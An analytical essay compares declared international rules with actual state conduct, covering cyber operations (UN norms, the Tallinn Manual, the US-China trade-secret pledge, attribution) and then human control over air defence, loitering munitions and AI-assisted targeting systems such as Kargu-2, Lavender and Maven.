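The main declared rules come from a UN group of governmental experts that met in several rounds. In 2015 the group agreed by consensus on eleven voluntary, non-binding norms. As Tsagourias notes in *The slow process of normativizing cyberspace* (2019), the group also affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter and the principle of sovereignty, applies to cyberspace. Almost all the experts were government officials, and their meetings often involved diplomatic negotiation, so the norms are decent evidence of what their governments were willing to say.

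One of the norms is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, through cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law. The norm doesn't specify those obligations, so a government that thinks the law permits an attack could carry it out and still claim to respect the norm. Under other norms, states should leave one another's computer emergency response teams alone and should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

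The next round of experts failed to produce a report in 2017 because they disagreed about whether and how some legal rules apply. In December 2018 the General Assembly created two groups with overlapping tasks, as the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Entering the Third Decade of Cyber Threats* recounts. The United States led the resolution for a new expert group, while Russia and China led the one for a working group that every UN member could join. In 2021 the expert group repeated the eleven norms, which are still voluntary, and explained each in more detail. A second working group finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which took over in 2026.

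In *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), the legal scholar Kubo Mačák argued that governments were extremely reluctant to commit themselves on controversial legal questions, and that their representatives used the vaguer word "norms" to avoid doing so. While states held back, Microsoft proposed norms for them, and a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia brought together independent legal experts to write the *Tallinn Manual*. The first edition (2013) dealt mainly with war, and the second (2017) added peacetime operations. Both contain numbered rules with commentary. The experts believed they were restating existing law, but their text does not bind states.

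Governments have since said more about how international law applies to cyber operations. By November 2022, 25 states had published their views, and in 2024 the African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members. Such statements are strong evidence of *opinio juris* (acceptance as law), but they also show a lasting disagreement about sovereignty. The Tallinn experts thought that a cyber operation could be unlawful just because it violated another state's sovereignty, even if it involved no force or coercion. Many governments now agree, but Britain maintains that sovereignty is only a general principle and doesn't create such a rule.

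### Eleven operations after the manual

States can easily make general statements about the law when nobody has just been attacked. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany therefore looked at what governments said after real operations. They chose eleven operations from the period after the first *Tallinn Manual* appeared, drawing on lists of significant incidents that two American think tanks maintain. For each, they examined how the victim and the accused state responded, and whether either referred to its rights and duties under international law as the manual describes them.

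From September 2012 into 2013, a series of attacks flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials told reporters that Iran was behind the attacks, which Iran denied. The United States asked other governments to help stop the traffic. The FBI looked into whether someone at the banks had hacked Iranian servers in retaliation. In March 2016 the Justice Department announced criminal charges against seven Iranians, whom it accused of working on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It alleged that one of them had also gained access to the control system of a small dam in New York State.

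When announcing the charges, the attorney general promised not to let any "individual, group, or nation" sabotage American financial institutions. The head of the FBI said that calling out the people and countries responsible would change behaviour. Both statements were about crime and deterrence, and neither identified a rule of international law that Iran had broken. The United States had leaked an accusation, organised a diplomatic response and brought criminal charges without having to say whether Iran had broken one.

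States reacted similarly to other well-known operations of the period. After hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama blamed North Korea but called the attack cyber vandalism rather than an act of war, and the United States imposed sanctions. North Korea denied responsibility but praised the attack. After Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats and accused Russia of violating established norms of behaviour, without saying whether any of those norms were legally binding. Russia denied interfering. Because the accused states denied the facts, they didn't have to discuss the law, and they revealed even less about their legal views than the victims did.

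Efrony and Shany concluded that states treat applying international law to cyber operations as optional. A victim state decides case by case, largely on political grounds, whether to treat an incident as a legal matter.

They also found that states operate on legal and non-legal tracks in parallel. A government can agree at the UN that the Charter applies to cyberspace while its agencies hack and retaliate without any legal explanation. For example, *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, was targeting individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the midterm elections. Mačák, in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, sees this unusual step as a sign that states are looking for creative ways to protect themselves.

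Finally, states varied the strength of their responses. They often chose retorsion, an unfriendly act that a state may lawfully take at any time, such as expelling a diplomat. A countermeasure would normally be illegal and is permitted only in response to another state's breach of the law, so a government that openly takes one has to claim that the law was broken. Retorsion requires no such claim, which makes it convenient for a victim state that wants to protest without saying what the law is.

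Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and found that some were much more interested than others in making the law more certain. They also found that governments had begun to respond together and to say more about the standards they were applying, and that a consensus seemed to be emerging against attacks on critical national infrastructure. In the eleven cases, victims plainly thought some operations were unacceptable and often punished them. The cases are better evidence of a norm than of a law, but they don't support the description of cyber warfare as "a virtual free-for-all" in a newspaper column that Johns quotes in *War Without Words*.

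The sample is biased towards incidents that someone reported and that the think tanks considered significant. It probably omits operations that victims quietly tolerated or responded to in secret.

### Is the law missing or unfinished?

Tsagourias accepts most of Efrony and Shany's description but doesn't find it alarming. States create, interpret and enforce international law themselves, so whether they respond to a breach has always depended on politics. Tsagourias borrows the legal scholar Oscar Schachter's image of a legal order as a three-storey building, with general principles on the top floor, specific rules on the middle floor and actual conduct on the ground floor. For cyber operations, states have filled the top and ground floors but are still building the middle one. They use the manual as an aid but won't adopt it wholesale, because they want to control how the rules are made.

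This is a good answer to the view that a rule isn't law if enforcing it is optional, since a speed limit is still law when the police let a driver off. The argument doesn't show that any particular rule is already law, though, and Tsagourias doesn't claim that it does. The argument about retorsion is weaker. Tsagourias calls retorsion a tool of international law because states use it to deter conduct, induce compliance or punish a wrong. But governments also expel diplomats for spying that they don't regard as illegal. An expulsion alone is evidence that the conduct was unwelcome, but an observer needs a statement from the government to learn whether it thought the conduct unlawful.

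Mačák explains why governments avoid such statements. In most fields, powerful states prefer permissive rules and weaker states prefer restrictive ones. Major naval powers, for example, have wanted free seas, while coastal states have wanted to extend their control farther out to sea. In cyberspace, the countries with the best offensive abilities also tend to depend most on vulnerable networks. They want permissive rules when they attack and restrictive ones when they defend, which Mačák calls the glass house dilemma.

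In May 2018, Britain's attorney general said that international law contained no rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. That October, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accused Russian military intelligence of several attacks "in flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which obligations Russia had broken. The attacks included stealing emails from a British television station and trying to get into the computers of the Foreign Office and a defence laboratory.

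The most obvious legal argument was that these intrusions violated British sovereignty. That argument would have been difficult to make about the television station even under the Tallinn experts' rule, because the experts thought an operation against such a target had to cause at least some loss of function, and copying emails probably doesn't. The argument about the Foreign Office would have been stronger if the hackers had changed or deleted data in a way that interfered with diplomacy. But Britain had rejected the rule five months earlier and could hardly rely on it. Under the International Law Commission's method, this practice would carry less weight because a state's whole record counts and Britain's was inconsistent. The accusation is still good evidence that Britain expected other states not to carry out such intrusions.

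Mačák is more hopeful about texts written outside government, which he describes as "norm-making laboratories". Only states can turn such a text into law, but their reactions to it can contribute to custom. In 1994 a group of experts published the *San Remo Manual* on war at sea, and the United States later told the International Court of Justice that it considered most of the manual's provisions customary law. Mačák thinks that even Britain's rejection of the sovereignty rule confirms the growing influence of the *Tallinn Manual*. The rejection does show that British lawyers took the manual seriously, but it is evidence against the rule itself.

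Boer's *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* makes the most searching criticism of the design of Efrony and Shany's study. *Lex lata* is the law as it is, rather than as someone would like it to be. The Tallinn experts had to claim that they were stating existing law, because a government lawyer who needs advice today has no use for a proposal. They gave dates for that law, June 2012 in the first edition and June 2016 in the second. Boer argues that Efrony and Shany accepted the experts' claim without questioning it and then asked whether states "follow" the rules. If the manual only restated older law, the study had no reason to leave out operations from before 2013, such as the 2007 attacks on Estonia.

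The dates also make the manual hard to prove wrong. If states act differently from its rules, the experts can reply that the law has since changed, or that the commentary allowed for the difference. The manual's director, Michael Schmitt, predicted that states would reject some of the rules. He was convinced that the United States would treat a massive cyberattack that disrupted American life as an armed attack, even if it caused no damage or injury.

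Boer is right that a different starting point could have produced a different set of cases. But the study's most important finding, that victims often punished an operation without saying which law it broke, would be true even if nobody had written the manual.

### A promise about trade secrets

The clearest declared rule to compare with measured conduct is a pledge the United States and China made in September 2015, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property meant to give its own companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed a similar commitment that November.

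The United States had been pressing for this distinction for years. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the press reported that the United States was preparing sanctions. China denied stealing commercial secrets before and after the pledge, so it gave up little by making the promise.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published an analysis of 262 network break-ins since early 2013, which it attributed to 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were at organisations in the United States. The number of successful break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall looked like compliance to many people.

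But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye thought several things had contributed, including pressure from the US government, public exposure of Chinese hacking and President Xi's reforms. Xi's campaign against corruption would have made it riskier for officers to hack companies for private profit. He was also reorganising the armed forces, and at the end of 2015 China placed many of its military cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. A government may well stop unauthorised theft because it wants tighter control of its hackers, without accepting that theft is wrong.

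The pledge could still have helped keep the numbers low after September 2015, and the threat of sanctions could have reduced them before then. The timing rules out only the simplest explanation, that China made the pledge and then changed its conduct because of it.

FireEye's count is also an imperfect measure of compliance because it covered break-ins, while the pledge concerned the purpose of a theft. Hackers who copy an aircraft engine's design may want it for the air force, which the pledge allowed, or for a state-owned manufacturer, which it didn't. An observer may learn the purpose only years later, if a suspiciously similar engine comes onto the market.

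The hackers may also have become harder to detect. If, to use invented numbers, FireEye had noticed 60 of every 100 break-ins in 2014 and only 6 of every 100 in 2016, its count would have fallen by 90% even if the number of break-ins hadn't changed. Detection is unlikely to have worsened that much in two years, so some of the decline was probably real. But FireEye saw signs that the remaining activity was more focused and calculated, so the true decline may have been smaller than the measured one.

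Any restraint did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which also gave the hackers access to those firms. American officials linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security and said the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. Britain also accused China of breaking its commitments. In 2021 the United States and many of its allies publicly blamed hackers linked to the same ministry for break-ins through Microsoft's email software.

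China denied these accusations too, and did not claim a right to steal commercial secrets. Like other denials, this is weak evidence that Chinese officials expect other governments to disapprove, but it doesn't show that they regard themselves as bound. The pledge seems to have established a rule that both governments will repeat in public and that the United States will try to enforce. The evidence that China followed the rule is much weaker, and neither government presented it as a legal obligation.

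### Rules that no one signed

Governments have been more consistent about an unwritten rule. They generally treat spying on one another's official networks as something to complain about and guard against, but not to punish severely. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for what they had done and that he thought American agencies would have done the same if they could.

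States' responses generally fit this tolerance. About 88 allegedly interstate cyber operations came to light in 2020, most of them espionage, according to *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*. Its timeline of sanctions for such operations lists at least 20 episodes starting in January 2015, so sanctions seem to have been the exception. The 2015 pledge is also evidence of this tolerance, because two governments negotiating about theft through computer networks chose not to include spying for national security.

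States' tolerance of cyber espionage has limits. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly because Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software. The operation seems to have been espionage, but thousands of organisations had installed the update, and American officials objected to its scale and to the burden it placed on private companies. In practice, the rule may be that a government can spy on another's networks if it does so selectively.

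Evidence that governments tolerate spying points to a social rule. Governments seldom claim a legal right to spy, and they keep most of their spying secret, so it adds little to customary law. The Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage doesn't in itself violate international law, though the way a state carries it out might. They found no general prohibition, which doesn't show that states have accepted a right to spy.

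The major powers have also refrained from openly destructive cyberattacks on one another. There is no public record of the United States, China or Russia using code to wreck another's power stations or kill its citizens. This could be because they fear retaliation, because such attacks are technically difficult, or because they want to keep their access to networks for spying. But physical destruction is also a conspicuous place to stop, in Schelling's sense, because it differs in kind from copying files.

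The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett have built a theory on this pattern. They argue that states compete in cyberspace all the time because their networks are constantly in contact, and that waiting gives the advantage to someone else. They say rivals have tacitly agreed that they may exploit one another's networks as long as the effects remain below those of an armed attack, which they call "agreed competition". Rivals find out where the limit is by acting and watching how others respond. On this theory, frequent operations needn't lead to war, and a state can safely be active against its opponents. US Cyber Command adopted a similar approach in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

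Some events fit the theory well. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment. According to press reports, Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with force. Both sides apparently regarded a cyberattack as less serious than an air strike.

Rivals may not have agreed to this, however. Each might stay below the level of an armed attack just because it sees nothing to gain by going further. The theory also came from people with close ties to American defence institutions, and it describes the competition in a way that suits American strategy. There is much less evidence that officials in Moscow or Beijing think they have agreed to anything.

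NotPetya is the hardest case for the theory. In June 2017, Russian military hackers put this malicious program into an update of Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the victims had no realistic way to recover their data. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disabled computers at many companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

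Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack in February 2018, eight months after it happened. The White House called it reckless and indiscriminate, and sanctions followed in March. The United States charged six Russian officers in October 2020. Russia denied responsibility. If agreed competition has an upper limit, either the limit is high enough to allow $10 billion of damage worldwide, or NotPetya crossed it and met a fairly mild response. Defenders of the theory can cite the mild response as evidence that the attack was within bounds, but if they always infer the limit from the response, no response could count against the theory.

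The official complaints suggest a more specific rule. Governments objected especially to a program that its makers could not control and that harmed companies with no part in the conflict. They said less about the fact that Russia had attacked Ukraine. This emphasis would match their objection to the scale of the SolarWinds operation.

On 23 December 2015, hackers shut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. UN experts had adopted a norm against attacking critical infrastructure only five months before the first attack. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, so these attacks are weak evidence about how major powers treat each other in peacetime. Even so, the international reaction was slow. The United States did not charge Russian officers over the blackouts until October 2020.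 Because the attacks drew so little immediate reaction, the norm was probably not yet much of a rule in practice.

In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, though it has so far caused no blackout. China denied the accusation. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning.

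The United States appears to do something similar. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the US had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid. If both reports are right, major powers make the same kind of preparations that they condemn when they are the victims. The UN norm covers damage to infrastructure but doesn't clearly cover access that could cause damage later, so neither side has to admit a breach.

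These intrusions also make the absence of destructive attacks between major powers weaker evidence of a rule against such attacks. Governments may have held back only because the situation they are preparing for hasn't arisen.

### Does naming the culprit build a rule?

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state carried out a cyber operation. It was rare before 2014 but has since become routine, and governments often do it jointly. Officials tend to present it as a way of building rules. The head of the FBI, for example, promised that calling out Iran would change behaviour.

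Unlike a secret response, an attribution makes the act public, so other governments can react to it, and shows that the victim objects. Its value depends on whether it also identifies a rule. The British statement of October 2018 referred only to international law as a whole, so it is hard to say which expectation it strengthened.

In 2022 hackers disrupted Albania's government websites and online services. Albania blamed Iran and cut off diplomatic relations with it in September. The United States supported Albania and said that Iran had disregarded norms of responsible state behaviour in peacetime, including the one against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. The evidence for that norm is better than it was after the first Ukrainian blackout, because the victim cut off relations over the attack and an ally connected the attack with a particular norm. It is not yet good evidence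 of a law, because the United States said only that Iran had disregarded norms.

When governments apply a rule only to their rivals, it is difficult to tell whether they are enforcing the rule or just acting against a rival. According to *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, an American think tank lists 36 states as suspected sponsors of cyber operations since 2005, but attributes 77% of the operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These four may be responsible for most of them, but the think tank relies on what governments and security companies disclose, and Western ones are unlikely to expose operations by their own side. Nobody in the West imposed sanctions after Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010 and that journalists traced to the United States and Israel.

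China has begun to make accusations of its own. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they accused of working for the US National Security Agency and attacking the Asian Winter Games and Chinese infrastructure. This could be mere retaliation for American accusations, but it widens the group of governments that publicly treat attacks on infrastructure as wrong and makes it somewhat harder for China to argue later that such attacks are acceptable.

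Other states often have little basis for joining an accusation. Germany, for example, maintains that international law doesn't generally oblige a government to publish its evidence when it attributes a cyber operation. Withholding the evidence protects intelligence sources, but a distant government that can't check the accusation then has a good reason to stay silent. Its silence is therefore not evidence about the rule.

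Repeated attribution has probably helped build a norm among the accusing states, especially about critical infrastructure. Its effect on the accused states is doubtful, because Russia and China have continued their operations despite years of accusations. To contribute much to customary law, the accusers would have to say which legal rule was broken, accept the same rule for their own agencies, and win agreement from a more representative group of states. The glass house dilemma gives the most capable accusers a reason to avoid these steps.

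### What carries over to AI

Much of this is likely to happen again with AI. Governments readily agreed that international law applies to cyber operations but struggled to agree on what it forbids, and the same could happen with AI. A country that uses military AI and also fears its rivals' systems has a reason to keep the rules vague, too. Promises that depend on purpose will be as hard to check as the pledge on trade secrets. If a government promised to use a language model only for defensive planning, a rival would have to know both what an officer asked the model and why.

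Victims will have less evidence of military AI use than they have of cyber operations. A cyber operation leaves traces with the victim, such as malicious code, records of connections or missing files. Competing security companies can examine these traces, which is how FireEye could count break-ins that China denied. When an army uses a model to choose a building to bomb, the people in the building have no record of the model and may never learn that software was involved. Rivals are then very unlikely to detect a breach of tacit restraint, which makes such restraint hard to sustain.

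The company that runs the model or the army itself will usually have the records of how the model was used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic had records of the hackers' requests, so it could describe how they had divided up the work and how much of it the model had done. The victims could have found the intrusions but would have had trouble discovering these details themselves.

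A company in this position provides valuable evidence, but others can't easily check its account. It also chooses which cases to publish, and may be slower to expose a government that is a customer. If an army runs a model on its own classified computers, the company may have no logs to publish, and if the model's weights are freely available, there may be no company involved. An absence of public accusations about military uses of AI would therefore be much weaker evidence of restraint than an absence of reported cyberattacks.

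## Human control as shown by weapons and targeting systems

Many governments declare that people must keep control over the use of force. Weapons in service for decades give some idea of how little human control governments have accepted in practice.

AutoNorms, a project that Bode leads at the University of Southern Denmark, has compiled much of this record. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that can circle over an area until it has a target, then crashes into the target and explodes. For each weapon, Bode and Watts recorded who makes and uses it, what its software can do and what is left for the operator to do.

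The team relied on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' press releases, the defence press and other researchers' databases. Ruigrok reports that the team also attends closed meetings with officials and industry representatives, and compares military systems with similar civilian ones, whose technical documents are easier to get.

Bode and Watts acknowledge that they couldn't see the rules of engagement, which tell a crew when it may fire, so a weapon that can attack by itself may never have been used that way. They also note that companies may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down when the United Nations takes an interest. The catalogues are good evidence of what states have bought, but much weaker evidence of how crews use it.

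### Air defence

In the 1970s, navies worried that low-flying missiles would reach their ships before crews could respond. One result was Phalanx, an American gun that entered service in 1980 and can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems, though this doesn't show how many of them let the systems fire automatically.

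These systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires within limits people set beforehand, and the operator can only stop it. Several short-range systems, including the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten seconds.

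Bode and Watts use this response time as a rough measure of human control, because nobody can deliberate properly about a target in six seconds. But six seconds is the machine's fastest response. A crew in manual mode may have longer, especially if the aircraft is still far away.

Operators may also have to act at once after hours with little to do, and they may not understand why the software has classified an object as a threat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. A British military inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

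Bode and Watts also examined three airliners that air defence crews shot down: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in 2020. They concluded that decades of using air defence systems had created an unspoken norm that a minimal role for the operator is appropriate. In their view, the accidents led to some changes in tactics but no serious reconsideration of automation.

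The accidents show how human control can fail but not how often it does, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Failures are also easier to study. Bode told Ruigrok that these crises often made people more willing to talk and led to more reports about how the systems worked.

There is better evidence that governments accept this practice. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States presented Phalanx and Aegis at UN talks as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that people authorised every release of a weapon and found every target, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. Both governments defended the arrangement as proper, so they seem to treat it as a norm and not just a habit.

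The norm may be narrow, though. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defensive systems are easier to control. The user is close by, knows roughly where the weapon will strike and can switch it off, and the targets are simple objects such as incoming shells and missiles. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has suggested that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control.

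The agreement between campaigners and the armed forces they criticise is strong evidence that a few seconds of supervision are acceptable for a crew defending itself against missiles. It is not evidence that they would accept the same for an attack on people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military system don't always apply to another, and the same is true of approval.

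### Loitering munitions

Many loitering munitions lack the features that make a ship's gun easier to control. The earliest ones, such as Israel's Harpy, were large and attacked radars, which give off a recognisable signal and are usually military. Since the early 2010s, companies have developed smaller models that soldiers can carry. Of the 24 in the catalogue, 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and manufacturers advertise several for fighting in cities.

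The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The person who launches one may not know exactly where it will strike, and civilians may enter the area before it does.

Most manufacturers state that an operator approves each strike and can call it off. But many of the weapons seem to have a latent ability to find and attack targets without approval. Bode thinks armed forces with such an ability may eventually use it, and argues that the use of loitering munitions already shows that states accept a lower quality of human control.

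This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for air defence. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist quoted by Bode and Watts, points out that "autonomy" in advertisements often means only the ability to steer towards a target that a person has already identified. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. The manufacturers also insist on an operator, which suggests they think their customers, or their customers' critics, still expect one.

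### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram, four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly for about 30 minutes and has a range of ten kilometres. In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces allied with the UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli.

In a report dated 8 March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel wrote that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The passage was one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. Journalists noticed it in late May, and many described the attack as the first by a killer robot.

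The paragraph is less definite than the headlines. It describes how the weapons were programmed, but not which mode they were in during any particular attack. The word "or" also leaves it unclear which kind of aircraft carried out a given strike. A second passage reports that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" under continual harassment from both kinds. But as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, the panel did not say for certain that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

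STM's advertising made the claim more believable. In a 2018 promotional video, STM called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with "both autonomous and manual modes". The video showed the drone detecting and then striking a parked pick-up truck. An April 2020 article in the Turkish defence press described deep learning algorithms and mentioned facial recognition.

After the UN report, STM described the drone differently. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and that the company had always thought a human should be involved. In July, STM said in a press release that the drone was autonomous only in navigation. In newer brochures, it dropped the word "autonomous" from the drone's description and stated that the operator carries out the whole strike, but it still listed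 an automatic target recognition system. A company spokesperson later called the UN's information speculative and unverified.

Bode and Watts think the UN report prompted STM to change its wording, probably without any change in the technology. The timing supports them. But the 2018 video also described an "ability to autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". If a person enters the coordinates, the weapon doesn't need to choose its own target, so STM may have been using "autonomous" loosely all along, and its later account could be more accurate than its advertising.

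Either way, STM's statements are evidence of a norm. In 2018 the company expected the word "autonomous" to attract customers, but in 2021 it expected the word to do harm. It denied that the drone could carry out an autonomous strike on retreating soldiers, rather than arguing that such a strike was acceptable, and appealed to the principle that a human should be involved. STM evidently thought that other people believed in that principle, which is a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense. But its earlier advertising suggests that the expectation is much stronger with journalists and the UN than with arms buyers.

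The new wording isn't evidence of a law, because a company's conduct doesn't count towards custom.

No public evidence shows which mode the Kargu-2 was in, whether it killed anyone in that mode, or exactly what its software could do in March 2020. Wreckage alone might not show the mode, because a drone can look much the same afterwards whether a pilot steered it into a truck or it found the truck by itself. An investigator would probably need the drone's stored data or the operator's testimony.

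### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a small attack drone. Both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the video feed and locks on to it, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

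A rule about human control can be tested when jamming cuts a drone's link, because following a strict rule would then mean losing targets. If armies believed that a person must be able to stop an attack until impact, they would have to give up the drone. Neither side does this, so their conduct counts against that rule, though it is still consistent with a rule that a person must choose the target.

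In October 2023, *Forbes* reported that Ukraine's Saker Scout drones were finding and attacking Russian forces without human oversight. That claim came mainly from the drone's developer, which had a product to promote. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it had recovered hardware to examine. Examining hardware can show what a drone is able to do, but not how often its crews let it operate that way.

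Russia also makes large claims about its use of AI. Bode and colleagues recount that in 2022 the head of a new AI department in the defence ministry said almost all of Russia's "high-precision" weapons included AI, while outside observers described Russia's use of AI in the first months of the invasion as minimal. The V2U suggests that Russia has since made progress, but neither government has published how many of its strikes rely on software to choose the target.

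### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support systems are used earlier, when people are still choosing targets. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises their account. Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, in many cases confirming only that the target was male. They knew that some of the names were wrong, and one described himself as a rubber stamp.

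The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to *The Guardian* that month. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law.

In both accounts, software organised information about individuals and people made the final decision. The accounts differ on whether officers treated the software's output as a list of targets and how carefully they checked it. The officers could describe what they and their colleagues did, but outsiders can't question them or tell how typical their units were. The military has records that could settle the matter, but it also has a strong interest in how people interpret them. Its published rule requires an analyst to verify each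 target, so a 20-second check of the target's sex would breach it.

Human Rights Watch has also documented four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This criticism is separate from the one about rushed checks, because an officer could spend an hour on a file and still be misled by bad data.

Officials have disclosed more about the use of AI in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In March, US Central Command publicly described using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's pace and scale, and Defense Department figures showed a surge in the use of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir.

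According to press reports, Maven worked with Anthropic's Claude model to identify priority targets and help choose munitions for them. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. That is harder to establish, because a mistaken strike could also result from old intelligence or a commander's haste, and an outsider would need the file on that strike to identify the cause.

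Britain has advertised similar gains for ASGARD, a prototype targeting network that its army tried out in 2025 during a NATO exercise in Estonia. The defence ministry said it could cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes. A person reportedly still makes the decision, although officials have not ruled out more autonomy later.

When armed forces describe these systems, they readily give figures for speed and volume. They rarely say how long a person looks at each target or how many proposals that person rejects, though those figures would reveal much more about human control.

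### Whose practice is visible?

Bode and colleagues compared the United States, Russia and China up to early 2023. All three were developing uncrewed weapons that need less human intervention, and all were sceptical, to different degrees, of new legal limits. Much less is known about Russian practice than American, and less still about Chinese practice, so their similar purchases don't show that they give operators similar amounts of control.

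American practice is the easiest to see because the Pentagon publishes policies and some usage figures, officials talk to the press, and companies announce contracts. Evidence of Russian practice comes largely from official boasts and from what Ukraine finds on the battlefield.

The evidence on China comes mostly from trade shows and demonstrations. Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901 can reportedly fly autonomously and identify targets, and in March 2026 China publicly demonstrated a drone swarm called Atlas. But its forces have not fought a major war in decades, so there is no combat record to compare with the declared policy. Only two of the 28 systems in the air defence catalogue are Chinese, and the AutoNorms team can't observe exercises in China or Russia. An observer therefore has no good basis for saying that Chinese crews exercise more or less control than American ones.

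The same problem affects claims about a global norm. Most public reporting on decision-support systems concerns Project Maven, the war in Ukraine and Israel's war in Gaza. Bode considers these cases representative because the uses are diverse, but they are also the cases in which journalists had unusually good sources or a government wanted publicity. They show that several capable armed forces rely on such software, but the practice of most other states is unknown.

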